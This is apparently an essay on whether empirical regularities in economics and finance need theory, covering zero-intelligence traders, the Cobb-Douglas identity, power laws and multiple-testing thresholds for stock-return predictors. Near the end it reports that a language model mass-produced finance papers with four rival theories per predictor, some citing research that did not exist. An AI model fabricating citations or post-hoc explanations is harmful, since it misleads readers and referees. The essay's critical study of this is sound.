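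Other observations do distinguish random buyers from rational ones. Random buyers spend the same average share of their income on food whether they are rich or poor, so Engel's law is evidence against random buying. Experimenters can also check whether a person's choices are consistent. In the coffee example, a household contradicts itself if it buys fewer than 10 bags at the old price and more than 10 at the new one, because each time it could have afforded the basket it chose the other time. A random buyer does this only one time in six, but over twenty independent pairs of choices would do it at least once about 97 percent of the time. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments that used random buyers as the rival hypothesis, and judges the "as if" defence of rational choice to be weak.

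### Traders who bid at random

The economist Israel Kirzner objected that the buyers in Becker's model respond to prices, but the model doesn't explain where prices come from. Gode and Sunder (1993) filled this gap with a double auction, in which buyers call out bids and sellers call out asking prices until a bid and an asking price meet. Each buyer has a private value for a unit of the good, and each seller has a private cost. Both profit from a trade at any price between the seller's cost and the buyer's value.

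Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, describes the design. Each market had 12 traders, and Gode and Sunder used five different arrangements of values and costs. They compared three kinds of trader:

- graduate students of business, who traded as they liked;
- "unconstrained" programs, which named random prices between 1 and 200;
- "constrained" programs, which also named random prices but never one that would lose them money.

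Efficiency is the total gain from trade as a percentage of the largest gain possible. It was close to 99 percent for both the students and the constrained programs, and about 90 percent or lower for the unconstrained ones. In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder (2023) recalls that he and Gode were so surprised they spent months looking for errors in their software. They found many, but none that changed the result.

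Suppose a seller with no costs auctions one item. One buyer values it at $100, and a large crowd of others value it at $50. Everyone bids a random amount up to their own value, and the highest bid wins. Somebody in the crowd will bid almost $50, so the first buyer wins only half the time. On average, the item is worth $75 to whoever gets it, which is an efficiency of 75 percent.

No other value for the crowd gives an efficiency below 75 percent. If the crowd values the item at $80, the wrong buyer usually wins but little is lost. If the crowd values it at $20, the loss is large when the wrong buyer wins, but that seldom happens. Efficiency is 84 percent in both cases. According to Sunder, letting sellers name prices as well raises the minimum from 75 to 81 percent if traders can keep bidding until they agree.

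High efficiency is therefore poor evidence that traders maximise their profits. But Gode and Sunder went too far in calling it largely independent of traders' motives. They described the ban on losses as a budget constraint that the market imposes. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, point out that no exchange could impose it. A buyer who has $500 and values a good at $80 can bid $300, and the people running the exchange would not know that this was a mistake. The programs avoided losses because their designers had built that much rationality into them, and the programs without it did worse. Sunder now describes the ban as a weak form of individual rationality, and the students' efficiency is evidence that they had at least that form.

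Prices are much better evidence of how people trade. Gjerstad and Shachat found that the standard deviation of prices within a trading period was typically 8.53 for constrained programs and 1.70 for people. Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that the programs' average price can also be far from the equilibrium price, where supply equals demand, if the supply and demand curves are not roughly symmetrical.

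Brewer, Huang and colleagues (1999), in *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand*, designed a market in which random traders should fail. In an ordinary experiment, the buyers with the highest values and the sellers with the lowest costs tend to trade first and then drop out. If the last buyer has a value of 65 and the last seller a cost of 55, the last price must be between the two, however badly the traders choose. Brewer and colleagues removed this constraint by immediately giving each used value or cost to another participant, so supply and demand never shrank.

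Sixteen students traded in each session. In the first stretch of trading, the average price fell from 81.2 over the first 100 trades to 63.4 over the last 93, close to the predicted range of 55 to 60. The variance fell from 85.5 to 6.5. Random programs made about 1.5 million trades under the same conditions, and their variance did not fall. The students must have been learning or reasoning in some way that the programs were not, though the experiment did not show how.

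### A production function made of accounting

A regularity can also be real and uninformative because the accounts guarantee it. In 1928 the mathematician Charles Cobb and the economist Paul Douglas proposed a formula for how output (*Y*) depends on labour (*L*) and capital (*K*). With typical modern numbers, it is

*Y* = *A* × *L*^0.7 × *K*^0.3

where *A* represents the state of technology. If this is right, 1 percent more labour raises output by about 0.7 percent. If competition also pays workers what their labour adds, wages will make up 70 percent of output. Fitted exponents have often been close to the actual shares of wages and profits, and many economists took this as support for both the formula and the theory of wages.

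But national accountants define output, in money, as wages plus profits:

*Y* = *wL* + *rK*

where *w* is the average wage and *r* is the profit on each dollar of capital. If wages are always 70 percent of output, then *Y* = *wL*/0.7 and *Y* = *rK*/0.3. Any positive number equals its own 0.7th power times its own 0.3rd power, so

*Y* = *Y*^0.7 × *Y*^0.3 = (1.84 × *w*^0.7 × *r*^0.3) × *L*^0.7 × *K*^0.3

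This is the Cobb-Douglas formula, with the bracket in place of *A*. If the bracket grows steadily, a regression with a time trend will fit almost perfectly, and the exponents will match the income shares. The algebra requires no assumption about technology or competition. Each machine might need a fixed crew, so that firms cannot replace workers with capital, and firms might set prices by adding 43 percent to their wage bill. Wages would still be 70 percent of output, and the formula would still hold.

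In 1974 the economist Anwar Shaikh used an invented economy to show that a regularity can appear whatever the mechanism. The economy's output per worker, plotted against capital per worker, spelled the word HUMBUG. Shaikh applied the method Robert Solow had used in 1957 to measure American technical progress. Solow had used observed income shares to calculate how much of the growth in output came from progress, removed that part, and fitted a curve to the rest. The HUMBUG economy also fitted a Cobb-Douglas curve almost perfectly.

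Solow replied that the procedure assumed competitive wages in order to measure progress and was never meant as a test. He also ran an ordinary regression with a steady time trend on the HUMBUG data and found practically no relation between capital and output. Shaikh answered that progress in the HUMBUG economy was not steady, and that a more flexible trend would restore the fit. Solow's regression shows that the identity alone cannot guarantee a good fit with a simple trend. A good fit therefore shows only that income shares were stable and that wages and profit rates moved smoothly.

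Herbert Simon showed that the same difficulty affects comparisons between firms or industries in a single year. Suppose every firm pays $70,000 per worker and earns 10 percent on its capital. In the accounts, output per worker is then $90,000 for a firm with $200,000 of capital per worker, $100,000 for one with $300,000, and $110,000 for one with $400,000. A Cobb-Douglas curve through the middle firm gives $88,500 and $109,000 for the other two. An economist who saw only noisy data would take the curve for a law of production, though the points lie on a straight line that follows from uniform wages and profit rates.

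Jesus Felipe and John McCombie have extended the argument to more complicated production functions. They conclude that nobody can learn about technology by fitting such functions to money values. Defenders reply that the identity holds in every economy, including one with a Cobb-Douglas technology, so it cannot show that the technology is absent. Jonathan Temple, one defender, thinks the identity is only sometimes a problem. The defenders are right that the critique does not refute the formula, but it does mean that a good fit is no longer a reason to believe it. Felipe and McCombie accept that the problem disappears if researchers measure physical quantities instead of money values. In a bottling plant, researchers can count the bottles, the hours and the identical machines, and no accounting identity determines how those numbers are related.

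The dispute matters because economists have taken the fit as evidence that workers earn what they add to output. Shaikh, in *Laws of production and laws of algebra*, traces the argument back to Ricardo's question of how income divides between wages and profits. If the exponents match the income shares by arithmetic, the match is no evidence about what workers add. Sabatino (2026), in *Humbug Labor Values*, argues that Shaikh's own evidence for the labour theory of value also results from rearranging accounting identities. That evidence is a high correlation between the labour that goes into an industry's products and the industry's sales.

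### Straight lines on logarithmic scales

Researchers have reported power laws for the sizes of firms, fortunes and share-price moves. Under a power law with exponent α, the proportion of cases larger than *x* is proportional to *x* to the power −α. For large share-price moves α is about 3, so moves twice as large are about eight times as rare. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, and for a long time many researchers judged whether data followed a power law by how straight the line looked.

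Other distributions can look almost as straight. Suppose that the logarithm of firms' sales follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5. This is a lognormal distribution, and its graph bends downwards all the way. A straight line fitted to five evenly spaced points on the graph, from 10 to 1,000 times the sales of the median firm, nevertheless accounts for 98.9 percent of the variation:

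| Sales compared with the median firm | True share of firms that are larger | Share according to the line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 17.9% | 21.5% |
| 100 times | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| 1,000 times | 0.29% | 0.34% |
| 10,000 times | 0.011% | 0.044% |

The line is fairly accurate within the range of the data, but beyond that range it overestimates the number of giant firms by a factor of four.

In 2009 Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman proposed a stricter procedure:

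1. Estimate the exponent by maximum likelihood instead of fitting a line to the graph, and estimate the size above which the power law begins.
2. Simulate many data sets that really follow the fitted law. Reject the law if no more than 10 percent of them deviate from it as much as the real data do.
3. Calculate whether the data are more probable under the power law or under a rival such as the lognormal.

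They applied this procedure to 24 data sets that other researchers had described as power laws. Seven failed the second step, including the fortunes of the richest Americans. The power law fit extremely well with no serious alternative in only one case, the frequency of words in English text.

Blake LeBaron had raised a similar doubt about financial markets in 2001. He simulated returns whose volatility combined three components, each fading at a different speed. The process has no true power law, but in samples about as long as the real records, its graphs looked much like those others had offered as evidence of a power law. His result does not show that real markets lack power laws. Larger samples can distinguish the two hypotheses, because the simulated graph eventually curves away from the straight line that a power law produces on logarithmic axes.

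Even a genuine power law provides little evidence about its cause. Suppose that new firms all start at the same size, grow by 5 percent a year, and have a 5 percent chance of closing each year. A firm takes about 14 years to double in size, and roughly half of all firms close in that time. Doubling the size threshold therefore roughly halves the number of firms above it, which is a power law with an exponent of about 1. The same argument would apply to towns or bank accounts, and it does not assume that they are well managed.

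Share prices can also develop power laws when traders have no strategy. Ladley describes models by Per Bak and colleagues and by Sergei Maslov in which traders place orders largely at random, yet large price moves are far more common than under a bell curve. In these models, the typical price change grows with the fourth root of time, so it only doubles over a period 16 times as long. In real markets, it roughly quadruples when the periods compared are long. As with the rival derivations of the square-root law, researchers had to look beyond the pattern itself to find evidence against a particular mechanism.

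### Forecasting with a law that needs very little

Mill distrusted an underived regularity because it might depend on some unknown collocation, or arrangement of causes. A law that follows from many different mechanisms is less vulnerable to this, because it can still hold when one of them replaces another. A coffee company can expect sales to fall after a price rise whether its customers are calculating, impulsive or stubborn. If they keep spending the same share of their income on coffee, the company can also predict the size of the fall.

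Economists often use the same demand curve to measure how much a price rise hurts buyers. They take the area beside the curve between the old and new prices, which is about $35 per household in Becker's example. This is a reasonable estimate of the loss if buyers are rational, but it doesn't measure a loss if they buy at random, because they then have no preferences that the price rise could frustrate. The blog essay *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) concludes that Becker had undermined welfare economics, in which economists infer people's well-being from what they buy. That conclusion is too strong if other evidence, such as consistent choices in experiments, supports rational choice, but the slope of the demand curve cannot provide that support.

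Similarly, a finance ministry could use the Cobb-Douglas formula to forecast output from expected employment and investment, as long as income shares and the trend in *A* stay as they were. But concluding that subsidising 10 percent more machines will raise output by about 3 percent would be risky. If each machine needs a fixed crew and no more workers are available, the extra machines will stand idle.

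In *The predictive power of zero intelligence in financial markets*, Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2005) tested a model of random orders on data from the London Stock Exchange. They measured how often traders placed and cancelled orders for each share, and used these rates to predict the share's spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices on offer. According to Ladley, the model explained 96 percent of the variance in spreads. This is excellent for forecasting, but it does not mean that London traders act at random, because their strategies may affect the rates that the model takes as given. An exchange planning to charge for cancelled orders would first have to find out how the fee would change those rates, which the model cannot predict because its random traders do not respond to fees.

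## How searching for patterns raises the standard, and whether theory lowers it

Nobody doubts that demand curves usually slope downwards, whatever the reason, but with return predictors it is often unclear whether there is any regularity to explain. A return predictor is a measurable feature of firms, such as how fast their assets grow, that somebody claims will forecast which stocks earn more. To test one, researchers typically rank firms by the feature once a year, buy the top tenth and sell the bottom tenth short, then calculate a t-statistic for the average difference in return between the two groups.

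Anyone with a database of company accounts can repeat this test thousands of times. From 242 items such as inventories, debt and market value, one can build 29,315 distinct ratios by dividing one item by another, or by dividing the yearly change in one item by the earlier level of another. If none of these ratios were related to returns, about 1,330 would still have a t-statistic above 2 or below −2. If the results were independent, the best would probably be above 4, and a reader who saw only that one would mistake chance for strong evidence.

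The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual 5 percent error rate by the number of tests. With 29,315 tests, this raises the threshold to about 4.8 standard errors and limits the chance of accepting even one useless ratio to at most 5 percent. But a threshold this high excludes most real predictors. If a predictor's true average return is three standard errors above zero, it has an 84 percent chance of passing a threshold of 2 and only about a 4 percent chance of passing 4.8.

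### A threshold of 3

Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2014), in *and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, applied this reasoning to academic finance as a whole. They collected 316 predictors from 313 papers and pointed out that researchers must have tried many more, since journals seldom publish failures. They used Bonferroni's correction, which they consider too strict, and milder ones that limit the false discovery rate, the share of accepted findings that are false. They concluded that a new predictor should have a t-statistic above 3.0, and that most claimed findings in financial economics are probably false.

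In 1973, Eugene Fama and James MacBeth published one of the first tests of this kind, with a t-statistic of 2.57. That was high enough then but would not be now. As more people search for predictors, it becomes more likely that a given published one got into a journal by luck, even though the later searches do not weaken the evidence in Fama and MacBeth's data. Harvey and colleagues therefore calculated how the threshold should have risen since 1967.

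They also wrote that a predictor derived from a theory "should have a lower hurdle" than one found by searching, but they thought 2.0 was too low for either. To see why a theory might matter, suppose researchers test 1,000 candidates, and the true average return of each real predictor is three standard errors above zero.

| Share of candidates that are real | Real ones above 2 | False ones beyond 2 | Share of findings that are false |
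|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42 | 43 | 51% |
| 50% | 421 | 23 | 5% |

Researchers would need a threshold of about 3.3 to bring the share of false findings in the first row down to 5 percent. If a theory picks out candidates of which half are real, they can keep the threshold at 2. A theory that does not raise the share of real candidates gives them no reason to lower the threshold. Researchers can investigate whether the theories in finance journals raise that share by comparing how predictors with and without a theory perform in later data.

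### Whether the threshold needs to rise

Chen (2018), in *Do t-Statistic Hurdles Need to be Raised?*, objects that a large number of tests does not by itself justify a higher threshold. If researchers test 1,000 candidates that are all false, about 50 will pass a t-statistic threshold of 1.96, and all of those findings will be wrong. But suppose they also test 1,000 real predictors, and 1,000 of the 2,000 candidates pass. The same 50 false ones are now only 5 percent of the findings. On this reasoning, keeping false findings to at most 5 percent requires a threshold above 1.96 only if the number of false candidates exceeds the number of candidates that pass at 1.96.

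The share of false candidates is hard to estimate because most of them are never published. Chen fitted a model to published predictors and got 90 percent confidence intervals of 0 to 70 percent for this share and 0 to 3.0 for the proper threshold. We therefore can't use the published record to justify a threshold of 3 or to show that 2 is enough.

The share of published findings that are false is easier to estimate, and Chen put it at no more than 22 percent, with 95 percent confidence. A simple calculation gives a similar figure for findings from pure searching. In a typical sample period, about 6,000 of the 29,315 ratios have t-statistics beyond 2, whereas luck alone would produce about 1,330. So even if almost every ratio were useless, only about 22 percent of those that passed this threshold would be false on average. *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability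 are likely true* (2022) also uses mindless searching as a worst case, and concludes that at least 75 percent of the published findings are true, or at least 91 percent by a more refined estimate.

Chen and Zimmermann (2018), in *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, estimated that correcting for publication bias should reduce published returns by only 12 percent, and that a threshold of 1.8 was enough for predictors that could pass journal review. They reasoned that returns differ too much across predictors for luck to explain.

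Much of the apparent conflict between these results and the claim that most findings are false comes from how one treats a finding that misses the higher threshold. In Chen's example, about half of the 1,000 findings have t-statistics between 1.96 and 3. Around 47 of those 500 are false, so a finding in that range has about a 90 percent chance of being true even though it fails Harvey's test. Findings above 3 are still far more secure, since only about 3 in 500 are false.

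Chen wrote or co-wrote all the work described here on this side of the dispute, and it deals mostly with one kind of finding. *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) warns that publication bias seems to be much larger in attempts to forecast the stock market as a whole. In these estimates, "true" means only that the average return in the original period was not just luck. It does not imply that the pattern will continue or that anyone has explained it correctly.

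### Published predictors against mined ones

Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, tested directly whether the theories and peer review behind published predictors help them to last. They have revised the paper several times. The version of March 2025 covers 173 published predictors, and the comparison works as follows:

1. Take a published predictor and note the years its discoverers studied.
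2. Search the 29,315 ratios for those with a t-statistic beyond 2 in the same years. About 6,000 usually pass.
3. Scale every strategy so that it earned 1 percent a month on average in those years.
4. Compare what the published predictor and the mined ratios earned afterwards.

The published predictors kept about 52 percent of their original return and the mined ones about 50 percent. The result was similar when Chen and colleagues used only mined ratios whose original returns and t-statistics were close to those of the published predictor. Even famous predictors had little advantage. The best known, the ratio of a company's book value to its market value, earned 0.61 percent a month after Eugene Fama and Kenneth French's original sample, while 163 comparable mined ratios earned 0.65 percent. However, momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well, earned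 0.72 percent, compared with 0.52 percent for comparable mined predictors.

The gap is somewhat wider in the December 2025 version. Varma's *The Emperor Has No Alpha* gives that version's figures as 56 percent for published predictors and 50 or 51 percent for mined ones. Adjusting for movements of the whole market changes these to 60 and 52 percent, but when the study adjusts for several other known patterns, the mined predictors do better. These differences are within the margin of error. The study therefore can't rule out a modest benefit from peer review, but it is strong evidence against a large one.

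In a search for patterns, what the candidates measure evidently matters more than how many there are. Harvey once suggested forming portfolios from the letters in companies' ticker symbols, the short codes that identify shares on an exchange. Chen and colleagues did this in 3,160 ways and kept the portfolios that had done best, but those portfolios later returned about zero. The accounting search tried nine times as many candidates, yet it found patterns that lasted.

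The comparison with ticker symbols suggests that the search through company accounts relied on some theory from the start. Accountants record inventories and debts because they think these affect what a company is worth, and nobody thinks the letter Q in a ticker symbol does. Requiring such a belief is much weaker than requiring a derivation, since a researcher cannot tell from it which ratios will matter or in which direction. But the belief is a reason to treat a pattern in company accounts more leniently than a pattern in ticker symbols.

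Chen and colleagues also ran a search using only the years from 1963 to 1980. The 20 items with the strongest results all belonged to themes that later became well known in the journals. For example, companies that rapidly expanded their assets, issued shares or built up inventories went on to earn less. Some of the best-known papers on these themes appeared only in the 1990s or 2000s. Average returns for the top 20 items were as high from 1981 to 2004 as before, then fell to about 40 percent of their earlier level. This is impressive, although Chen and colleagues already knew the later literature when they assigned the items to themes by hand.

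Hindsight can also make a search look more profitable than it would have been for an investor at the time. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) noted that many studies of machine learning in investment start from predictors that researchers discovered only later. When they used a broad set of signals an investor could have constructed in real time, the strategies still made money, but significantly less than the earlier studies reported.

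### Why half of the return disappears

A predictor's return can fall because the original return was partly luck or because traders learned about the predictor. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, separated the two by looking at the years between the end of a study's data and the study's publication. Any luck in the original return should not carry over to those years, but most traders have not yet read about the predictor. Compared with the original sample, returns for 97 predictors were 26 percent lower in that interval and 58 percent lower after publication.

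McLean and Pontiff treat the 26 percent as an upper limit on the effect of data mining, because some traders may have seen drafts. They attribute the other 32 points to trading by people who had read the research. In support, they found higher returns among shares that are risky or expensive to trade, where exploiting a pattern is harder.

Harvey and colleagues objected that an earlier version had dropped 10 of 82 predictors because their original results could not be reproduced. If those 10 had lost their entire return and the other 72 had lost 26 percent, the average loss would be 35 percent, so the upper limit of 26 percent is less certain than it looks.

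The timing of the drop in returns is also ambiguous, because cheaper information and trading could explain it about as well as publication. Chen and colleagues found that returns fell from 0.72 to 0.37 percent a month when they split each predictor's history at the end of its original sample, and from 0.71 to 0.31 percent when they split all of them at the end of 2004, when fast internet connections had become common. Jacobs and Müller (2017) studied 231 predictors in 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. This counts against an explanation based on the internet alone, since other countries got it too, but American traders may have been quicker to use it to trade on the predictors.

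A return predictor can therefore be a true empirical law and still stop holding once people know about it. Engel's law does not have this weakness, because nobody can make money by removing it. Results about how quickly return predictors fade should not be extended to household budgets or brand loyalty.

### Results by type of explanation

A theory should be most useful if it explains why traders will not remove a pattern. In his textbook on asset pricing, John Cochrane hopes that predictors based on fundamental economic risks will prove the most robust. If some shares earn more because they lose heavily in recessions, investors who read about this have no free profit. They may even avoid the shares, which would lower the price and raise later returns. But if shares earn more because investors have overlooked something, the extra return should shrink as investors learn about it.

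Chen and colleagues read the papers behind the 173 predictors and classified their explanations as risk, mispricing or agnostic. Agnostic papers took no side or offered no explanation. One, by Rolf Banz, concluded that small companies earned more but that it was not at all clear why. A regression in the March 2025 version implies the following:

| Explanation in the original paper | Number of predictors | Share of original return kept |
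|---|---|---|
| Risk | 34 | 34% |
| Mispricing | 105 | 54% |
| Agnostic | 34 | 67% |

Risk-based predictors faded faster than agnostic ones, the reverse of what Cochrane hoped, but the groups are small and the gap is only about two standard errors. The evidence that risk-based predictors fade is much stronger than the evidence that they fade faster than others.

Mathematical models did not help either. Only 24 of the predictors came with one, and the more elaborate the model, the lower the later return. Selale Tuzel, for example, argued that companies owning a lot of real estate are riskier because buildings are hard to get rid of when business is bad, and supported this with a detailed model of the economy calibrated to American data. Her predictor earned 0.08 percent a month from the end of her sample in 2005 to 2023. If its returns varied as much as those of a typical predictor, the standard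 error would be about 0.24 percentage points, so the true figure could still be as high as half a percent a month. Only six predictors had models this rigorous, which is too few to establish that rigour leads to lower returns.

In the abstract of an earlier version, Chen and colleagues said that predictors with risk explanations or equilibrium models did worse than others. In the latest version they are more cautious, saying that published and mined predictors are similar across many kinds of research, including research that offers such explanations or models, and that only agnostic research shows signs of doing better. Varma puts the advantage of agnostic research at 9 to 31 percentage points, depending on the measure.

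The greater durability of agnostic predictors may come from their data rather than from their lack of a theory. Many of them use past share prices, which the 29,315 accounting ratios do not include, and several of these price-based predictors have done well.

The classification also relies on what the original papers said, and the joint hypothesis problem makes it hard to check whether those papers were right. Chen and colleagues suggest that journals often mistook mispricing for risk. If so, the risk-based predictors failed because their derivations were wrong, and a correct derivation might still have been useful.

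himaginary (2026), in *does peer reviewed research help predict stock returns*, quotes the limits that the latest version sets on its own findings. They concern predictors published between 1973 and 2016, used one at a time, and the returns are too noisy to show why peer review did not help more. The study therefore tests theory as financial economists practised it in those years. It gives little reason to doubt that a theory with the record of Newton's would help.

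### The case for a causal model

In *Causal Factor Investing* (2023), Marcos López de Prado argues that finance needs more causal theory. He thinks researchers should state which variables cause which before they estimate anything, and complains that papers on return predictors almost never do. Without a causal model, researchers cannot know which other variables to control for, and a wrong choice can reverse the sign of a result.

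Suppose companies that pay off debt earn higher returns over the following year, and that a credit agency's rating at the end of the year depends on both:

return = 0.5 × debt paid off + luck

rating = debt paid off + return + other influences

Let luck and the other influences be independent, each with a variance of 1. An analyst who includes the rating as a control variable will find

return = −0.25 × debt paid off + 0.5 × rating

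The analyst would wrongly conclude that paying off debt lowers returns. Among companies with the same final rating, those that paid off more debt must usually have had worse returns, or their rating would have been higher. More data would make the analyst more confident of the wrong sign. The false equation also fits better than the true one, leaving half as much variation unexplained.

Leaving out a variable that affects both the predictor and the return causes a different error. If well-managed companies both pay off debt and earn more, paying off debt will be correlated with higher earnings even if it doesn't raise earnings.

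López de Prado's evidence is mainly mathematical results and simulations like this, together with the disappointing returns of funds that use published predictors. The mathematics is correct, but it does not show how often real studies make these errors. The funds' poor returns are weak evidence for his diagnosis, because luck in the original samples and competition between traders would also produce them.

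His argument has less force against the strategies that Chen and colleagues tested. They ranked companies by one feature that investors already knew and measured what happened next, without control variables. The debt example would fail such a test because nobody knows the year-end rating when the year begins. A pattern caused by good management would pass, and an investor could profit from it for as long as well-managed companies keep paying off debt. Someone would need a causal model to predict what will happen if a badly managed company pays off its debt, or whether the pattern will survive a change in the tax treatment of interest.

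A direct test of his proposal would compare ratios found by data mining with predictors whose discoverers wrote down a causal model first. By his own account, the literature contains hardly any such predictors. The six elaborate models that Chen and colleagues examined are the nearest substitute, but a model of a whole economy calibrated to past data can still include the wrong causes.

### Four theories for one pattern

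A theory can select good candidates only if it exists before the search. In finance, researchers often develop the theory afterwards, which critics call HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known". According to *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (2025), a working paper by Robert Novy-Marx and Mihail Velikov, referees and editors encourage this by asking for an "economic story" even from researchers who are poorly placed to provide one.

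In *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, Novy-Marx and Velikov (2026) showed how easy such stories have become to produce. They began with the same kind of search through accounting ratios. Of 17,074 ratios with long enough records, 7,102 had significant returns, while luck alone would produce about 850. Stricter ways of forming portfolios reduced these to 640, and adjusting for six known patterns in returns reduced them to 183. A comparison with more than 200 published predictors left 96, or 95 in the paper's final version.

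They then gave the results to a large language model, an AI system that writes text. The model invented a name for each predictor and wrote four complete papers about it, each with a different theory of why the predictor works. Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work* reports that this produced 380 papers in about 12 hours. Each paper's introduction developed a hypothesis and cited earlier research to support it, though in the working paper's version some of the cited research did not exist.

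The four theories can't all be the main reason for the same pattern. If they are rivals, their probabilities add up to at most 100 percent, so their average probability is at most 25 percent, however convincing each one sounds. A reader who saw only one of the four papers would not know this.

The experiment also shows why a theory of this kind adds little support to the pattern. Suppose a writer can find a plausible theory for 95 percent of real patterns and for 95 percent of accidental ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so having a theory is no evidence that the pattern is real. Novy-Marx and Velikov did not measure the second percentage, because they gave the model only predictors that had passed strict tests. Repeating the experiment with ticker symbols, or with the true results reversed, would test whether the theories are any less convincing.

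A derivation written after the result can still be valuable, as Newton's explanation of Kepler's laws was, if it belongs to a theory that other observations also support. A theory of why something predicts returns can gain such support if it has consequences that its writer has not yet checked. If investors overlook information in company accounts, for example, the pattern should be strongest among companies that few analysts follow. If the extra return is a reward for risk, a strategy that exploits the pattern should lose money in recessions. An economist has to test these consequences on new data to learn anything about which theory is right.

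### What advance commitment would restore

In *Optimal Post-Hoc Theorizing*, Chen (2025) uses a simple model to work out when theorists should commit themselves before seeing the data. In one version, there are 100 ideas of varying quality, and a noisy test measures the quality of each. Half of all theorists are good and can tell which two ideas are best. The others have no insight. Journals publish an idea only if its measured quality is above 2.

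If theorists must choose an idea before seeing the data, a good theorist passes about 20 percent of the time and a bad one about 4 percent, so about 84 percent of published ideas come from good theorists. If they can look at the data first, a bad theorist picks the best measured result of all 100 ideas and passes about 98 percent of the time, while a good theorist considers only two ideas and passes about 36 percent of the time. Only 27 percent of published ideas then come from good theorists, and the true quality of published ideas is about 30 percent lower than when theorists choose first.

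But looking at the data also helps theorists find better ideas. In Chen's simulations, this benefit outweighs the harm if even good theorists can rule out less than three quarters of the ideas, or if the data are considerably less noisy. He thinks both conditions hold in modern economics, and concludes that researchers should usually theorise after seeing the data and should not follow plans written in advance.

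This conclusion depends on Chen's assumption that readers want the best idea and do not mind an exaggerated estimate of its quality. That assumption suits an investor choosing among strategies much better than it suits someone deciding whether to believe a law. Chen also assumes that every idea is eventually tested on new data, and recognises that his analysis is irrelevant to theories that never are.

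He takes the comparison of published and mined predictors as evidence that good theorists are rare in finance. Part of that result may come from theorising after the fact, the practice he defends. In the example above, half of the theorists are good, but this practice fills the journals with the work of the others. Even then, published ideas would be about 30 percent better than mined ones. The real difference is much smaller, so either good theorists are scarcer than in the example or their insight is weaker.

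Committing to a pattern in advance mainly helps readers judge a law by showing how many patterns the researcher tried. A researcher who names one ratio and a direction beforehand has about a 2 percent chance of getting a t-statistic above 2 by luck, while one who searches all 29,315 ratios is practically certain to find many. With advance commitment, the ordinary threshold is therefore adequate again for most purposes. This does not require a derivation, because a researcher who has no idea why asset growth predicts returns can commit to it just as firmly as one with a theory, and success would be equally good evidence against luck.

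*Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) tested the MinervaScore, a grade meant to separate skilful investment strategies from lucky ones. The score had worked on artificial data, where the right answers were known. The researchers then fixed a set of strategies and their grades before opening a sealed set of later returns. The correlation between grades and later performance was about 0.01. They also tested the deflated Sharpe ratio, a measure by David Bailey and López de Prado that, as *EverMine* (2026) explains, deals with repeated testing and the selection of good results. Its correlation was 0.006. Because the researchers had fixed the grades in advance, they could not search for a version of the score that happened to work. The evidence against both measures is slightly weaker than these correlations suggest, since only 45 percent of the strategies made a positive return after adjustment,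 which left little success to predict.

The main drawback of commitment is the time it takes. Harvey and colleagues point out that data held back from a search are not new if researchers have already seen them, so a real test has to use future data. Returns on a typical predictor have a standard deviation of about 3.5 percent a month. If its true return is 0.37 percent a month, roughly what published predictors have earned after their original sample periods, an investor would wait about 30 years for an even chance of a t-statistic above 2. Data from other countries can shorten the wait if the researcher has not looked at them and markets there work similarly.

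Language models make it harder to find unseen data. *EverMine* warns that a model may have read historical prices, and research about them, during its training. A theory that it proposes "before" a test on old data may therefore be based on results it has already seen. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Do Financial Research?*, let a language model propose 280 accounting predictors for American shares, test them on data from 1963 to 2024 and revise its ideas in response to the results. Of the 270 that it could test, 159 had t-statistics beyond 1.96 in the predicted direction. After the researchers removed overlapping predictors, 38 remained, and 24 of these passed a Bonferroni threshold of 3.81. But only 2 to 8 of the 38 still had significant returns after adjustment for known patterns, depending on which standard model of share returns the researchers used.

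Most of the predictors in that study passed a strict correction for searching but were too similar to known ones to count as discoveries. Ideas that the model derived from first principles succeeded 47 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for those it reached by analogy. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern for human theorists, but the model was probably trained on their work, and it was given the returns before it revised its ideas.
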